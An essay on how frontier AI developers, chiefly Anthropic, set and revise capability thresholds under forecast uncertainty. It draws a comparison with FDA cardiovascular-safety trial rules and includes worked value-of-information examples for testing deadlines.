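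Anthropic's successive policies are the best-documented example of a company struggling with wide uncertainty. The first (Anthropic 2023) set a fixed buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing that would have produced the same model without any improvements in method. Anthropic promised to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them with about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test could then quadruple its effective compute before the next and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

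Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the sixfold buffer equaled about six months of progress, and the remaining 1.5-fold margin equaled about six weeks.

Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict the distance to the threshold. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, though it thought it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

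Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls instead for informal forecasts of how much test results will improve before the next full round of testing. For existing models, it applies the stricter rule that led to the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. According to a footnote, there could be a substantial period when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk.

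Not knowing how large a buffer should be is normally a reason to make it larger. Anthropic instead removed its sixfold buffer and applied caution only to models it had already built, which left it less protected against fast growth in capabilities. Still, a buffer that nobody could verify might have given false reassurance, and Anthropic was open about its reasons for removing it.

### The threshold Anthropic could not confidently rule out

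The same policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Once a model reached it, the policy required stronger security and a written case that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

At first, Anthropic could rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That became harder as models improved. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, well inside that range. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule it out with confidence. Doing so also required more subjective judgement than the company would have liked.

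When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This let Anthropic do work similar to what the AI R&D-4 threshold required without first deciding whether each model had crossed it.

This was a sensible response to a wide band. But a report does not restrict what a model can do, and it is far less burdensome than the safeguards for the next threshold, AI R&D-5. Those included security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model's weights.

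### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explains that models had approached some thresholds, but it was unclear whether they had passed them. Within this "zone of ambiguity", the company could still add safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. American politics had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels alone.

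Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so that they were easy to provide, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals, grades its progress towards them, and issues Risk Reports every three to six months.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that the new policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly precautions the company had taken, including aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying the Mythos model.

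Both accounts can be true. Under the old rule, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it. As its tests became less conclusive, the rule would have applied more often, and the safeguards it required might have been impossible for one company to build. A company will probably repeal such a rule before obeying it. But the inconclusive tests explain only why the rule would have applied so often. Anthropic was unwilling to keep it because of the difficulty of the safeguards and the behaviour of rivals. Calvin's complaint is strong because a commitment to stop matters most when a company is unsure how dangerous its models are.

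The ambiguity remains in the new policy. One way to meet its threshold for automated AI research is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, probably caused by automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised accelerations in its progress straight away. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier,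 it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic therefore based this decision on a projection, though the quoted passage gives no percentile. The decision's practical effect is less clear. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold, so a finding about future models might not trigger it.

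### Who has to narrow the band

The choice of rule affects who pays for better evidence. If a company has to act only when someone proves its model is dangerous, the people who want it to act must find the proof. If it has to act until the upper bound falls below the threshold, the company has a reason to pay for tests itself.

American drug regulators have used the second approach. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) combined earlier trials of a diabetes drug and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%.

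In December 2008, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told makers of new diabetes drugs to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with and without the drug. The next step depended on the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates.

| Upper limit of the risk ratio | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Run a larger safety trial before approval |
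| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Generally run a further trial after approval, to show that the limit was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further trial of this risk |

A drug could look harmless on the central estimate and still fail. For a trial with two equal groups, *n* events in total and an estimated ratio of exactly 1, the upper limit is roughly:

exp(3.92 ÷ √*n*)

The company would need about 45 events to bring the limit below 1.8 and about 224 to bring it below 1.3. The FDA could approve a drug on the smaller amount of evidence while the company collected the rest.

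The resulting trials found effects that the rule was not designed to detect. Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013) studied 16,492 patients in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. The ratio was 1.00, with an upper limit of 1.12, but patients on the drug had 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure. Zinman, Wanner and colleagues (2015) tested another drug in *Empagliflozin, Cardiovascular Outcomes, and Mortality in Type 2 Diabetes*. That drug reduced the main group of events by 14% and deaths from cardiovascular causes by 38%.

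In 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance, which had been expensive to follow, because none of the trials run under it had found an increased risk of heart attacks and other events caused by blocked blood flow. The FDA proposed asking for broader safety data instead.

AI companies could not copy the timetable, because these trials took years. A drug stays the same while researchers study it, but AI developers replace their models within months. Companies could still use two limits, giving vetted users access once the upper bound fell below the looser limit, and everyone else access once further tests brought it below the stricter one.

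In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say that frontier developers, rather than the businesses that build on their models, should be responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events. That seems right, since only the developer can test a model before anyone else has access to it. They would have governments set the severity of harm that society will accept.

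### Bands that are narrower than the evidence

A company that has to narrow its band has an incentive to choose a method that gives a narrow one. Suppose two growth models fit the past equally well, but one projects a horizon of 8 hours and the other 16 hours, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Giving both models equal weight produces a 95th percentile of 25 hours and a 26% chance of reaching the 16-hour threshold. An analyst could narrow the band just by dropping the second model, which would lower the 95th percentile to 14 hours and the chance of reaching the threshold to 2.3%.

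The choice of data can have the same effect. An analyst might leave out the noisiest readings, or add assumed results where a test no longer gives information. The analysts of Astra's unwritten reasoning did the latter when they added ten imaginary benchmarks. A company can guard against this by listing the models and data it will use before it sees the results, and by publishing the projection from each reasonable alternative.

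If the chance of a crossing is 31% before a test, the chances after each possible result must average 31% when weighted by how likely each result is. A test that could lower the estimate must therefore also have possible results that would raise it. A company that lowers its estimate after every test may have been lucky, but outsiders should ask whether it chose its methods because they produced lower estimates.

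### What further testing is worth

Raman and colleagues recommend more testing when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold for intolerable risk. A larger sample would narrow the interval and show more clearly whether the true effect was below the threshold. This works well for chance variation, which halves when a trial has four times as many participants, but it does much less to reduce uncertainty about how fast the next models will improve.

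Suppose that safeguards ordered by a certain date will be ready in time, and that safeguards ordered later will not. They cost 10 units and prevent a loss of 100. The chance of a crossing is 31%, so doing nothing would cost 31 units on average, and the company should pay the 10 units. If a perfect test could tell it whether a crossing was coming, it would pay only 31% of the time, at an average cost of 3.1 units. The test is therefore worth at most:

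10 − 3.1 = 6.9 units

Real tests are worth less. In the next table, accuracy means the chance that the test gives the right answer, whether or not a crossing is coming.

| Accuracy of the test | Chance of a crossing after a reassuring result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 90% | 4.8% | 3.4 units |
| 95% | 2.3% | 5.2 units |
| 100% | 0% | 6.9 units |

The test with 80% accuracy gives the company information, but it is worthless here because it can't change the decision. The safeguards are worth ordering whenever the chance is above 10%, and it is still above 10% after a reassuring result. Before paying for a test, a company should ask which result would change its decision and how likely that result is.

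Even perfect information has no value for this decision if it arrives after building must begin. In the invented example, the expected loss from waiting grows gradually. A one-month delay would raise the chance that the threshold comes before the safeguards from 31% to 40%. If each late escalation causes a loss of 100 units, the delay adds about 9 units of expected loss, more than a perfect test could save.

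The company can avoid this trade-off by starting to build while it tests. If half the cost is still unspent when a reassuring result arrives, the company can cancel the work and save 5 units.

### A default with a date

Before it starts testing, a company can set a deadline to keep uncertainty from delaying a response indefinitely. If by that date it still cannot show that the chance of a crossing is below the level that justifies the response, it responds.

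With the costs above, that level is 10%, so the deadline is the day the projection's 90th percentile reaches the threshold. In the invented example, that was 3.1 months ago. If the developer had begun extra testing when the 95th percentile reached the threshold, 4.6 months ago, it would have had about six weeks to narrow the band. With a standard deviation of two doublings, it would have had nearly three months. Under this rule, a developer with a wider band therefore starts testing earlier and has more time for it.

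The default should apply separately to each response. If a hold on release requires a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, uncertainty alone will not trigger it while the median is below the threshold. Uncertainty alone will often trigger more testing, which requires only a 5% chance. The company can then respond to uncertainty for years without holding back its models the whole time.

Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this approach. Anthropic treated a threshold as passed when it could not show otherwise. It also aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested.

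A deadline can lead to hurried testing. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but extended the interval to six after finding that the shorter one made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. If the response starts by default on a set date, whether or not testing is finished, the team can take longer over a difficult test.

The company also has to decide who can move the deadline. A better test will nearly always be a few weeks away, so if the people who want to release the model can postpone the deadline to wait for it, the default may never take effect.
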